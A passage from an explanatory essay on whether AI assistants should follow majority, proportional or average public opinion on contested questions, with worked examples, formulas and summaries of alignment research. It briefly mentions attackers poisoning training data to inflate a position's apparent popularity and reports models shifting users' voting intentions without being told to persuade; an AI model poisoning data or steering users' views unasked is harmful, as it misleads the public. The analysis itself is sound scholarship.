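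Lotteries can also prevent the same people from being rejected everywhere. Jain and colleagues report that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools. Suppose ten employers each interview 10 per cent of the same applicants. If they all use the same ranking, 90 per cent of applicants never get an interview. If each employer holds its own lottery with equal chances, that share falls to $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent.

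This case for lotteries supports the proportional default only by analogy. Broome weights the lottery by the strength of each patient's claim, while the proportional default would weight it by the share of the public that favours each patient. If everyone slightly preferred the first patient, the second would have no chance, even if their claims were almost equal. If a tenth of the public would choose patients by race, race would decide a tenth of the allocations.

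The analogy works better for groups who disagree about a shared policy, such as how much weight to give time on the waiting list. If 40 per cent of people favour a different rule from the majority, a lottery applies their rule in about 40 cases out of 100, so each group gets its share of the outcomes.

### When nobody gains by lying

A lottery over people's opinions is a random dictatorship, so nobody has a reason to lie about their opinion. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) proves this for AI systems under two main conditions.

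First, each person's satisfaction with a decision must be a weighted sum of its features. If $\phi(x,y)$ lists the features of option $y$ in situation $x$, and $\theta_n$ lists how much person $n$ cares about each feature, that person's satisfaction is

$$u_n(y \mid x) = \theta_n \cdot \phi(x,y).$$

For a kidney, the features might include years on the waiting list and years of life gained.

Second, the designer must fix each person's chance of being drawn before anyone reports their preferences. If the designer raised the chances of people with rare opinions after seeing the reports, people could gain by pretending to hold a rare opinion. When the chances are fixed in advance, people do best by reporting honestly, even if they don't know their own chance.

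In a random dictatorship, people gain nothing by exaggerating a preference, because only its direction counts. RLHF doesn't always offer the same protection. If raters' choices reflect how strongly they feel, someone who mildly prefers an answer may choose it only 60 per cent of the time. That person gains influence over the model by choosing it every time.

However, this is not a strong reason to prefer the proportional default to the majority default. Wojtowicz and colleagues study choices between two options, and their proof covers any rule under which an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely. A separate majority vote on each choice meets this condition, so nobody gains by lying under that rule either. The lottery has an advantage when there are three or more options. Under the majority default, supporters of a basic income might falsely name job training as their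 first choice to stop a higher minimum wage from winning.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that drawing a new person for each decision gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one person to make every decision. Their measure adds up people's satisfaction with each decision separately, so contradictions between decisions don't lower it, though they would probably bother users of an assistant.

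### What the lottery costs

Suppose 100 people care equally about a decision and are split 60 to 40. Give each person 1 point for getting their way and −1 for not getting it, so that tossing a coin would give a total of 0 on average. Following the majority gives 60 − 40 = 20 points. The lottery gives

$$0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times (-20) = 4 \text{ points},$$

which is 80 per cent less. The loss looks smaller as a number of people, since 52 of the 100 get their way on average instead of 60.

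The lottery can do worse than a coin toss if a few people care much more than the rest. Suppose nine people mildly prefer option A, worth 1 point to each, and a tenth strongly prefers B, worth 20 points. Choosing B gives a total of 20 − 9 = 11 points. The lottery chooses A nine times in ten, for an average of −8.8, compared with 0 for a coin toss and −11 for the majority default. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no choice of weights can guarantee a random dictatorship any fixed fraction, however small, of the best possible total, unless only one person's welfare counts.

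Other assumptions give a limit that depends on the number of options, $m$. According to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), the best total in the standard model can be on the order of $m^{3/2}$ times the lottery's. If people are more likely to vote for options they like more, the factor is at most $m e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how closely votes follow preferences. Both figures grow with the number of options, which is a concern for an assistant that can give countless different replies.

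Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from four sets of human choices and calculated how a lottery with equal weights would perform. The last column of the table shows how people split on the average choice.

| Dataset | What people chose between | Welfare lost compared with the best total | Average split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 15.7% | 83 to 17 |
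| Community Alignment | Two AI responses | 26.0% | 80 to 20 |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 76 to 24 |
| Moral Machine | Two groups in a car accident | 41.8% | About 70 to 30 |

The lottery's losses are far below the worst case. They are smallest where people agree most, so the lottery has the least disagreement to represent. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features count in a recipient's favour and differed over how much those features count.

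These results come from calculations, not from systems that made real decisions. The food data cover only 19 people. The Moral Machine result is especially uncertain because the estimated preferences correctly predicted only about 60 per cent of held-back choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Errors in the estimates could make people appear to disagree more than they do.

When people's choices closely followed their preferences, welfare varied less from person to person under the lottery than under RLHF or the rule that maximised total welfare. Some people in the Community Alignment data were still worse off under the lottery than if the AI had chosen at random. Someone who is always in a 40 per cent minority gets their way 40 per cent of the time under the lottery, but would get it 50 per cent of the time with a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe an alternative that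 maximises total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. It prevents such losses, but the higher the floor, the more it lowers average welfare.

### Where variation helps

Proportional variation is most clearly useful when the user wants the spread of answers itself, as when a researcher pilots a survey on simulated respondents. In story generation, another of Wagner and Abend's examples, the model has no facts to get wrong, so its output can vary as human writing does.

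Brainstorming needs variety too, but not necessarily in proportion to opinion. In the survey on income inequality, 55 per cent of people chose a higher minimum wage and 10 per cent chose tax cuts for the wealthy. If an AI drew ten answers at random in those proportions, it would suggest the minimum wage five or six times on average and leave out tax cuts 35 per cent of the time. A user who wants ideas would do better with a list that gives each option once.

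Safety rules should not vary at all. Suppose 95 per cent of the public thinks an assistant should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the assistant picked an opinion at random from the public for each conversation, someone who asked in 20 conversations would have a 64 per cent chance of getting the instructions. Picking one opinion permanently for each user would stop repeated attempts from working, but one user in 20 would always be able to get the instructions.

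Varying answers also make poor advice for someone who will act on them. A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home may give up his flat after one conversation and be told in the next that he should have stayed there. Even if the advice matches public opinion across thousands of families, that doesn't help her decide what to do.

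## What becomes of minority positions?

Suppose a tenth of the population disagrees with everyone else on every contested question. An assistant that follows the majority default never voices this group's view, while one that follows the proportional default voices it in one conversation out of ten. A member of the group who asks the second assistant about ten subjects in separate conversations will hear their side once on average, and has a 35 per cent chance of never hearing it.

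Under the average-person default, a minority position's effect on the answer depends on the kind of average. If nine people in ten want 12 weeks of parental leave and the tenth wants 52, the median is 12, and it would still be 12 if the tenth person wanted 500. The mean is 16 weeks, so the minority moves the answer a little, but an AI that gives only that number leaves out the arguments for 52.

### How averaging shrinks a minority

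When a system chooses between two options, averaging people's preferences can give a minority less influence than its share of the population. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies other researchers' proposal for self-driving cars, which was based on the Moral Machine data. The proposal represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of an accident, such as the ages of the people at risk. A developer averages the weights across the population, and the car picks whichever option scores higher with those averages.

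To keep the analysis simple, Feffer and colleagues assume two groups whose members all agree with one another. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the two groups' weights and $\alpha$ the minority's share of the population. The averaged weights then lie at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi},$$

and the minority gets its way in a fraction $\psi/\varphi$ of the disputed choices. For a minority of one tenth, this gives the following results.

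| Share of choices on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 17% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 7.0% |
| 83% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 0% |

The more a minority disagrees with everyone else, the less often it wins. A group that disagrees on everything never wins, because its weights point in exactly the opposite direction to the majority's and only partly cancel them. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean is worse for minorities, because the majority then wins every dispute.

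People can also distort an average by exaggerating. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always overstate its preferences by enough to cancel the minority's influence. Whenever the two sides reach a point where neither can gain by changing the preferences it reports, the majority wins every dispute.

The proportional default avoids both problems, but economists have objected that a lottery leaves too much to chance. A developer could instead keep count over a series of decisions and let each group get its way about as often as its size warrants. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used Moral Machine data to compare five proportional rules with approval voting, which picks the option that the most people approve, and with a single model trained on everyone's choices. Approval voting and the single model made the same decision in 84 per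 cent of rounds, and each agreed with the proportional rules less often. The experiment was small, but it suggests that pooling everyone's preferences in one model has much the same effect as letting the largest group decide.

### Minority opinions and minority groups

A minority opinion is one that few people hold. Members of a minority group, such as a religious or ethnic minority, may hold all sorts of opinions. They may agree with most of the public about the minimum wage, while someone from the largest ethnic group may want to abolish inheritance.

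Protecting minority opinions can harm minority groups. Suppose a tenth of the public thinks the members of a small religion should lose the right to vote. Under the proportional default, the assistant would defend this opinion in one conversation out of ten, including with members of that religion. An assistant following the majority default would never defend the opinion unless most of the public came to share it.

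Another tenth of the public might think that the country should have no army. Most people would call that reasonable dissent, even if they thought it foolish. A survey would record 10 per cent for each opinion, so it gives a developer no grounds for treating them differently.

### When the minority cares more

Counting heads ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would gain 1 point from a policy and 40 per cent would lose 5. If the majority gets its way, the average result per person is

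$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4.$$

A lottery would still let the policy go ahead 60 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.84.

A minority with a share $m$ of the population loses more in total than the majority gains only if each of its members loses more than $(1-m)/m$ times what each majority member gains. This threshold is 1.5 times for a minority of 40 per cent, 9 times for 10 per cent and 99 times for 1 per cent. Adding up gains and losses therefore protects small minorities only when their members each lose far more than each majority member gains.

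If a policy raises the welfare of 90 per cent of people by 1 point and lowers that of the other 10 per cent by 5, for example, the average gain is 0.4. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) contrasts two theories with different implications for this case. John Harsanyi imagined someone choosing rules for a society with an equal chance of being any person in it. If that person wants the highest expected welfare, they should accept the policy. John Rawls thought that gains for some can't simply make up for severe losses to others, so he would object if the 5 points stood for a loss such as that of a basic liberty. A survey could be used to estimate the size of the loss, but not to determine which theory is right.

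It is hard to estimate how strongly people hold their views. Researchers can ask them, but one person's 8 out of 10 may be another's 5, and people who know that the score matters have a reason to exaggerate. Legislators who care intensely about one bill can show this by offering their votes on other bills in exchange, which poll respondents cannot do.

An assistant's answer also differs from a law in that it usually causes losses only by changing what people believe or do. But it can hurt people directly too. A gay couple whose assistant kept telling them that their marriage should be illegal would have reason to mind, even if the law never changed.

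### The pressure of majority opinion

Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in 1831, argued in *Democracy in America* that the majority there had more power over thought than any king. A writer who offended it kept his legal rights but lost his friends, his readers and any hope of public office. He also described a gentler pressure. People who regard each other as equals see little reason to defer to any one person, but they don't have time to examine every question themselves, so they tend to trust whatever most people think.

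The first argument hardly applies to an assistant, because an assistant doesn't ostracise anyone, but the second does. People often ask an assistant because they don't have time to work something out. Under the majority default, it would give them the most popular view and might not tell them why it chose that view.

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), feared social pressure more than bad laws because it is harder to escape. He argued that unpopular opinions should be heard because they may be true, or may contain a part of the truth that the popular opinion lacks. Even if they are false, he thought, people who never encounter them come to hold the true opinion as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.

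Mill's reasons support letting users hear a minority's arguments, but they don't require the assistant to agree with the minority. However, Mill also wanted people to hear an opinion from someone who believes it, because opponents tend to present it weakly. This counts against balanced summaries and slightly favours the proportional default, under which the assistant would argue wholeheartedly for a rare opinion, though to few users.

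Defenders of majority rule reply that protecting one group often means harming another. If 60 per cent of people would gain 5 points from a policy and 40 per cent would lose 1, a minority veto leaves people an average of 2.6 points worse off than the policy would. Those who use a veto aren't always vulnerable. In 1922, southern senators, who were a minority in Congress, blocked a bill against lynching that the US House of Representatives had passed, which denied Black Americans its protection.

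This reply is weak against an assistant that only mentions a minority's view, which takes other users only a little time to read, but it is much stronger against any rule that lets a small group decide what an assistant may tell everyone else.

### How well models represent minorities

Organisers of a public consultation can use a language model to summarise thousands of comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether such summaries neglect minority opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions from Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives. They had various models summarise the opinions, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person's opinion.

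They defined a minority in two ways:

- Some participants said that their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented these people less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.
- Software picked out opinions that were unusual among those on the same side or topic. The average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. For comparison, the best and worst of 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall summary quality.

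The two definitions picked out largely different people, with an overlap below 10 per cent. One participant praised tariffs for restarting conversations about race and didn't regard this as a minority view. Another, who claimed to hold a minority view, wrote that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. Such hesitation is common among the self-described minority and may partly explain their lower scores, since a vague opinion is harder to represent. The scores are also uncertain because they came from a small model trained on human ratings, whose judgments of individual summaries correlated with people's at only about 0.48.

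Most users, though, ask for an answer rather than a summary of comments. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026, first released in December 2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues tested how many viewpoints a single answer represents. They recruited 1,208 Americans and tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 60 contested questions. Each participant wrote their own view on three questions, rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on statements by other participants.

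The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held that viewpoint rated it at least 4 on average. A model's score was the share of viewpoints it covered. A second version of the score weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who held it.

The study found six viewpoints on gun control. About 61 per cent of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5 per cent wanted some regulation but also affirmed the constitutional right to bear arms. An answer that covered only these two viewpoints would score 0.33 on the measure that counts all viewpoints equally and 0.66 on the measure that weights each by its share of participants.

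The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 when every viewpoint counted equally, and averaged 0.48 when larger groups counted for more. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated the score of an answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question, as a perfect majority default would. It would cover about 17 per cent of viewpoints, less than half as many as any of the models, but it would score 0.52 when larger groups counted for more, higher than seven of the eight models.

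In a separate study, models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. Including minority views may make an answer seem biased to some readers, so a bland answer that leaves them out may seem more neutral. But the comparison covers only seven models and 15 questions, so it is weak evidence of a general trade-off.

### Could a majority default enlarge the majority?

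An assistant can change people's opinions without being told to. Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people discuss politics with several language models. The researchers told the models to include their own subjective thoughts but didn't tell them to persuade anyone. People of all political orientations became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. ChatGPT's advice also shifted people's moral judgments in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues.

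These shifts don't show that opinions became more alike, since moving people towards an unpopular view makes a population more divided, at least at first. Under the majority default, however, every shift is towards the view most people already hold, so any influence the assistant has will tend to narrow the range of opinion.

The effect could build up if the developer kept updating the assistant from new surveys. Suppose that everyone uses it, and that in each round a fraction $a$ of the people who disagree with it change their minds. A minority that begins with a share $m_0$ of the population will have

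$$m_t = m_0(1-a)^t$$

after $t$ rounds. If the minority starts at 40 per cent and one opponent in ten changes sides each time, it falls to 24 per cent after five rounds and 14 per cent after ten. If only one in fifty changes sides, it is still at 33 per cent after ten. Each new survey would report a larger majority, and the assistant would appear to be representing the public better than before.

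The assistant could even turn a survey error into a real majority. In the earlier example, where some respondents agree with every statement, a survey shows 50.5 per cent support for a view that only 45 per cent of people hold. If the assistant voiced that view and persuaded a tenth of the people who disagreed, real support would rise to the 50.5 per cent that the survey had wrongly shown.

An assistant that gave the median answer would narrow the range of opinion, because people who wanted very little parental leave or a great deal would move towards the middle. The proportional default would leave the overall split about the same, since each side would gain about as many converts as it lost.

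Real people are less passive than those in this model. News changes their minds, some users would resent the assistant's view and become more committed to their own, and others would switch to a rival product. A majority default would therefore probably enlarge the majority somewhat, especially if one assistant dominated the market, but any estimate of the effect's size over several years is a guess.

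### A floor of support

A developer could require the assistant to mention every view that more than, say, 5 per cent of the public holds. Users would then always hear about a minority view held by a tenth of the population. But answers would be longer, since as many as 19 views could meet that threshold on a single question.

Any such floor is arbitrary, and surveys measure small groups badly. In a survey of 1,000 people, a view held by 6 per cent of the population has about a one in ten chance of showing up at 5 per cent or below. Splitting a view into several versions can also push each version under the floor. Stray adds that an attacker could plant false material in a model's training data to make a position look more popular than it is.

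A floor also doesn't show whether a view deserves a hearing. The proposal to take the vote away from a small religion would pass, since it has 10 per cent support in the earlier example. The belief that the Earth is flat would pass too, with the same support in Wagner and Abend's figures. A new scientific hypothesis that only a few researchers hold would fail, unless the developer also admitted views with some evidence behind them, as Sorensen and colleagues do when they define a reasonable answer. Stray would also include positions that have serious consequences for many people. These additions would require someone to judge the evidence and the consequences.

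### Putting the worst-off group first

Another option is to train a model to satisfy whichever group it currently serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with a theorem about ordinary RLHF, which gives each response one score for everybody. They prove that the resulting model must fall short of what a group wants by at least

$$C\,\varepsilon\,(1-\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share of the raters, $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $C$ depends on the training set-up. Between a group of 10 per cent and one of 1 per cent, the last factor rises only from 0.90 to 0.99. For small groups, then, being unusual makes more difference to this minimum than being even smaller.

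Their own method has three steps:

1. Choose a number of groups and give each its own reward model.
2. Assign each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, refit each model to its raters, and repeat until the groups settle.
3. Train the language model in small steps, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and moving the model towards what that group prefers.

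In symbols, the aim is to find the model

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big],$$

where $r_u(y)$ is group $u$'s score for response $y$, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70 per cent of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, this fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A language model trained on that reward model's scores beat the starting model in 55 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards but only 45 per cent by the minority's. With the new method, the figures rose to 57.5 and 60 per cent.

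Both groups can gain like this only when their wishes are compatible. In a smaller test, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But if one group supports a ban and the other opposes it, an assistant can't take both sides in one answer.

When groups want different things, putting the worst-off group first can greatly reduce average satisfaction. Suppose that one answer gives nine tenths of people 10 points of satisfaction and the remaining tenth 2 points, while another gives everyone 3. The method picks the second answer, although average satisfaction falls from 9.2 to 3. It also requires comparing satisfaction between groups, but people's choices between pairs of responses don't show how satisfied one group is relative to another. Adding 5 points to all of one group's scores would leave its predicted choices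 the same, but it could change which group counts as worst off.

The method doesn't account for why a group is dissatisfied. If an assistant defends everyone's right to vote, people who want to deny the vote to members of a religion may be the least satisfied group, and training would then move the model towards their view. A developer could leave them out, but would first have to decide that their wishes don't deserve to be met.

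### Equal approval from every side

Stray uses the term "maximum equal approval" for the proposal described earlier, to choose the answer that all sides most agree represents them fairly. It gives a minority of one tenth as much weight as the other nine tenths. He justifies this by the equal dignity of the people who hold the opinions, without claiming that the opinions are equally good.

The proposal could mean choosing the answer with the most equal approval across the two sides, or the one with the highest approval on its least satisfied side. If 80 per cent of one side and 60 per cent of the other approve of answer A, and 55 per cent of each side approve of answer B, the first reading favours B, although both sides like it less. The second favours A, and seems better because nobody gains from the extra equality.

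Even the best answer to a contested question may still get little approval. Stray suggests that perhaps only 20 per cent of each side would approve of the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. People with strong views often see careful, balanced reports as biased against them.

Somebody also has to decide who the sides are, which Stray considers perhaps the hardest part of his proposal. He thinks as few as three to five groups may be practical, fewer than the six viewpoints on gun control. A small group could block answers by refusing to approve any that include its opponents' arguments. If people who want to take the vote away from members of a religion counted as a side, an answer that simply defended equal voting rights would fail the test. Stray accepts that developers can build moral commitments into AI systems, but they can't use maximum equal approval to choose those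 commitments.

### Rights that no majority can override

The last remedy is to settle some questions without relying on public opinion. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues for this using the work of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin thought that judges should interpret the law so that it fits past decisions and shows the community's principles in their best light. Two of those principles, fairness and justice, can conflict. Fairness, in his sense, means respecting what most of the community believes, but justice may require a judge to protect someone from those beliefs.

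Dworkin proposed settling the conflict with a higher-order principle that political decisions should mostly follow majority opinion, but that this requirement weakens or disappears when serious constitutional rights are at stake. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* applies the idea to AI systems trained on principles that the public has chosen. If every principle has the same status, a popular one can override a minority's interests. The essay therefore proposes adding a higher-ranking set of principles to protect minority rights and guide the model in settling conflicts. The model would have to recognise from the context when a question involves basic rights.

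This would deal with the proposal to take the vote away from members of a religion. An assistant could follow public opinion on parental leave and still refuse to argue for disenfranchising anyone, whether the idea had 10 per cent support or 60. Rights would give much less protection to the tenth of the population with unusual opinions on taxes or the army, because losing an argument about taxes doesn't violate anyone's rights.

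*Alignment as Jurisprudence* acknowledges that it is unclear how to build such a hierarchy into a model. One possibility it raises is to add the higher principles to the training list and mark their special status. The essay also suggests that members of the public could judge test cases in which principles conflict, so that the model learns which ones take priority. But if a simple majority decided those cases, the majority would also decide how much protection minorities get from it.

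Neuman points out that strong support for a discriminatory policy doesn't make it just. A developer who agrees must still decide which policies are discriminatory and which rights come first. On abortion, each side says a basic right is at stake, and the number of people on each side doesn't settle which is correct.

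## Is the popularity of a view a reason for an AI to voice it?

In most countries, an assistant that defaulted to the majority view would tell users that eating meat is morally acceptable. If a user asked why, the accurate answer would be that most people think so. That is an odd reason to give someone who already knows the majority view and wonders whether it is wrong.

### What people think and what is right

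*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) illustrates the problem with the argument that few people tell the truth, so it is ethical not to tell the truth. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise describes only what people do, not what they ought to do. "Most people think eating meat is acceptable, so it is acceptable" fails in the same way. Philosophers often call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. To avoid it, an argument for a moral conclusion needs at least one moral premise.

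Kim, Donaldson and Hooker distinguish two ways to give a machine values. In mimetic alignment, the machine copies people's behaviour, survey answers or language. Anchored alignment ties the machine to values that matter for their own sake, such as honesty or health. All three defaults based on public opinion are mimetic.

A mimetic assistant might be only as honest as the average person. If the average person lied in one conversation out of 20, an assistant that matched that rate over a million conversations a day would lie in 50,000 of them. An anchored assistant would always be honest, except in familiar cases, such as when a gunman asks where your spouse is.

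The missing moral premise could be that machines ought to have our values. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker accept that this makes the argument valid, but they reject the premise for two reasons. Most people cheat a little, so the machines would too. People also don't want to have the values they observe in others, because they see bad behaviour as well as good.

Both reasons are stronger objections to copying people's behaviour than to copying their opinions. Someone who pads an expenses claim will usually still say that cheating is wrong, and an assistant that matched stated opinions would say so too. The case against matching stated opinions must therefore depend on questions where most people sincerely approve of something wrong.

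### Fairness as the missing premise

A better moral premise concerns how to treat people who disagree. The argument would then go like this:

1. People disagree about many moral questions, and nobody can prove their answer to everyone else.
2. An assistant that serves all of them should give each person's view equal weight.
3. Following public opinion gives each person's view equal weight.
4. So the assistant should follow public opinion.

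The second step is a moral claim, so the argument doesn't commit the naturalistic fallacy. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives reasons to accept the first two steps. He doubts that any existing moral theory contains the whole truth. He also argues that even someone who had found the truth couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason, so building their theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it.

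The third step is weaker. An assistant that set out every serious view and backed none would also treat people equally, and arguably do it better, because the majority default counts minority views in the survey but leaves them out of the answer. The fairness premise is therefore not a reason to choose any one of the three defaults over the others.

Accepting a decision is also different from believing it is right. Someone who voted against a lower speed limit has a good reason to obey it, because the vote was fair, but can still think it is a mistake. An assistant that says eating meat is acceptable is making a claim, not a rule for everyone to live under, and a fair count of opinions doesn't make that claim true.

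If the reason for following public opinion is that everyone's view deserves equal weight, it can't justify an AI arguing that members of a small religion should lose the vote, even if most people want that. The same fairness argument therefore gives a developer who accepts it a reason to stop following the majority on some questions.

Gabriel argues that an AI system can't become ethical just by learning from people's choices or beliefs, because people may be mistaken and their preferences may have adapted to bad conditions. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, he points out that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little. If underpaid workers told a survey that their wages were fair, an assistant that matched their answers would tell the next worker who asked that the wages were fair.

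He looks instead for principles that people with different moral outlooks could each accept for their own reasons, and considers human rights a promising candidate. This approach still relies on people's views, but it requires much broader agreement than a majority.

### Popularity as evidence

Popularity could also matter as a sign that a view is correct. In 1785 Condorcet, the mathematician who described voting cycles, published a result now known as the jury theorem. Imagine a question with two possible answers, one of them right. An odd number $n$ of people vote, and each has the same probability $p$ of choosing the right answer, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

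$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

As the number of voters grows, this probability approaches 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if $p$ is below one half.

| Number of voters | Each is right 51% of the time | Each is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

So a crowd can be very reliable if its members are each slightly more accurate than a coin toss, and wrong almost every time if they are slightly less accurate. When the theorem applies, it supports the majority default over the proportional one, because an assistant that sometimes voiced the minority's answer would be wrong more often.

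Taken literally, the theorem also justifies far too much confidence. If each person is right 51 per cent of the time and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, a lead of $d$ votes makes the odds that the majority is right

$$\left(\frac{0.51}{0.49}\right)^{d} \text{ to } 1.$$

If a poll of 10,000 people splits 52 to 48, the majority leads by 400 votes, and under the theorem the odds that it is right are about nine million to one. Nobody should be that sure about the death penalty because of such a poll, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail for questions like this.

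The assumption that voters judge independently is an obvious one to doubt, because people pick up moral and political opinions from their families, churches, parties and newspapers. Suppose that 1,001 voters each take their opinion from one of 11 newspapers, and that each newspaper has 91 readers and is right 51 per cent of the time. There are then only 11 independent judgments, and the majority is right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent if all the voters judged independently.

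A popular assistant would make this worse, because people who adopted its opinions would be like readers of the same newspaper.

Competence is harder to assess. Researchers can test whether people are right about the boiling point of water, but there is no agreed correct answer on abortion to test them against, so nobody can show whether $p$ is above or below one half. People may also share a bias. For example, all living voters have an interest in leaving the cost of their pensions to people who aren't born yet.

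Some people are also better judges of a given question than others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses raters who decide whether a text is harmful. People harmed by a kind of text tend to know more about its effects, but they may be a small minority of the raters. Suppose that 90 per cent of raters recognise an antisemitic trope 40 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent recognise it 90 per cent of the time. The average recognition rate is 45 per cent. Because this is below half, adding more raters in the same proportions makes the majority less likely to recognise the trope.

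The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists. Someone who thinks moral questions have no right answers can't use it to defend the majority's view.

Popularity is a much better guide to conventions, where what people accept helps to determine what is right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker use the example of a driver who pushes into a busy road from a side street. In some places this is dangerous and rude, but in others drivers expect it and make room. Kim and colleagues judge such cases by the principle that you may act on your reasons only if you can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act on them too. Shoplifting fails this test, because if everyone who could get away with it did it, shops would improve their security and nobody could get away with it. Pushing in passes the test where it is normal, because traffic there already flows that way.

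Local opinion matters when it is one of the facts a principle applies to. For example, an assistant can rely on popularity when a user asks how much to tip in New York. The ethics of eating meat is different, because an animal's suffering doesn't depend on how many people accept eating meat.

### What earlier majorities believed

At Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837–38, delegates voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker use this to show that voting can be a good way to make political decisions and still be a poor guide to morality. An AI that defaulted to the majority view among those delegates would have told every user that the exclusion was right.

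Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, compared with 94 per cent in 2021. In 1958, an AI that defaulted to the majority view would have told every interracial couple who asked that they shouldn't marry, while one that voiced each view in proportion to its popularity would have supported them in about 4 conversations out of 100.

A defender of public opinion can reply that these examples are chosen with hindsight and leave out the many questions the majority of 1958 got right, such as whether murder is wrong. Educated elites didn't always do better. The delegates in Pennsylvania were a political elite, and a developer of the time who wrote principles for an assistant might have written the same exclusion into them.

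This reply partly succeeds. The historical cases count against any default built on the moral beliefs of one period, including a developer's own. But a stated principle can give people grounds to criticise a practice that the people who wrote it accepted. Americans who opposed slavery could appeal to the Declaration of Independence, which says that all men are created equal, even though a slaveholder drafted it. A survey result contains no reasons, so critics can't appeal to it in the same way.

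History also gives good reason to expect that some of today's majority views are wrong, though it doesn't show which. An assistant therefore has a reason to avoid presenting a popular moral view as settled just because it is popular. It shouldn't adopt minority views instead, since most of those are probably wrong too.

### Would a majority default slow moral change?

Moral views sometimes spread from a minority to the majority, and a default that favours majority views could delay the next such change. A simple model shows how long that delay could be.

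Let $x$ be the share of people who hold a new view, starting at 10 per cent. Each year, arguments and experience win over 3 per cent of those who reject it. An assistant on the majority default argues against the view and wins back a fraction $a$ of its supporters. While the view is in the minority, its share changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.03\,(1-x_t) - a\,x_t,$$

and if nothing else changed, it would settle at $0.03/(0.03+a)$.

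| Supporters the assistant wins back each year | Time until most people hold the new view |
|---|---|
| None | 20 years |
| 2% | 32 years |
| 4% | Never, because support levels off at 43% |

In the second row, the assistant switches sides after 32 years and speeds up the change it had been delaying. In the third, a view that would have won without the assistant never wins. The proportional default causes no delay in this model because the assistant converts equal numbers in each direction.

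The rates in the table are invented. An assistant might also give people evidence that changes their minds for the better. An experiment by Costello and colleagues in 2024 found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Whether an assistant's influence speeds up or slows down moral change depends on what the developer trains it to say.

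Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the problem in more detail. They represent a user's values as a point $V$, and the assistant's record of those values as a second point $M$. A third point $E$, which they call the environment, stands for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. In the basic version, the points move according to

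$$\dot V = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V-M).$$

Here $w$ is how quickly the user adapts to new conditions, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its record, and $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates that record. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the user's values end up trailing behind by

$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

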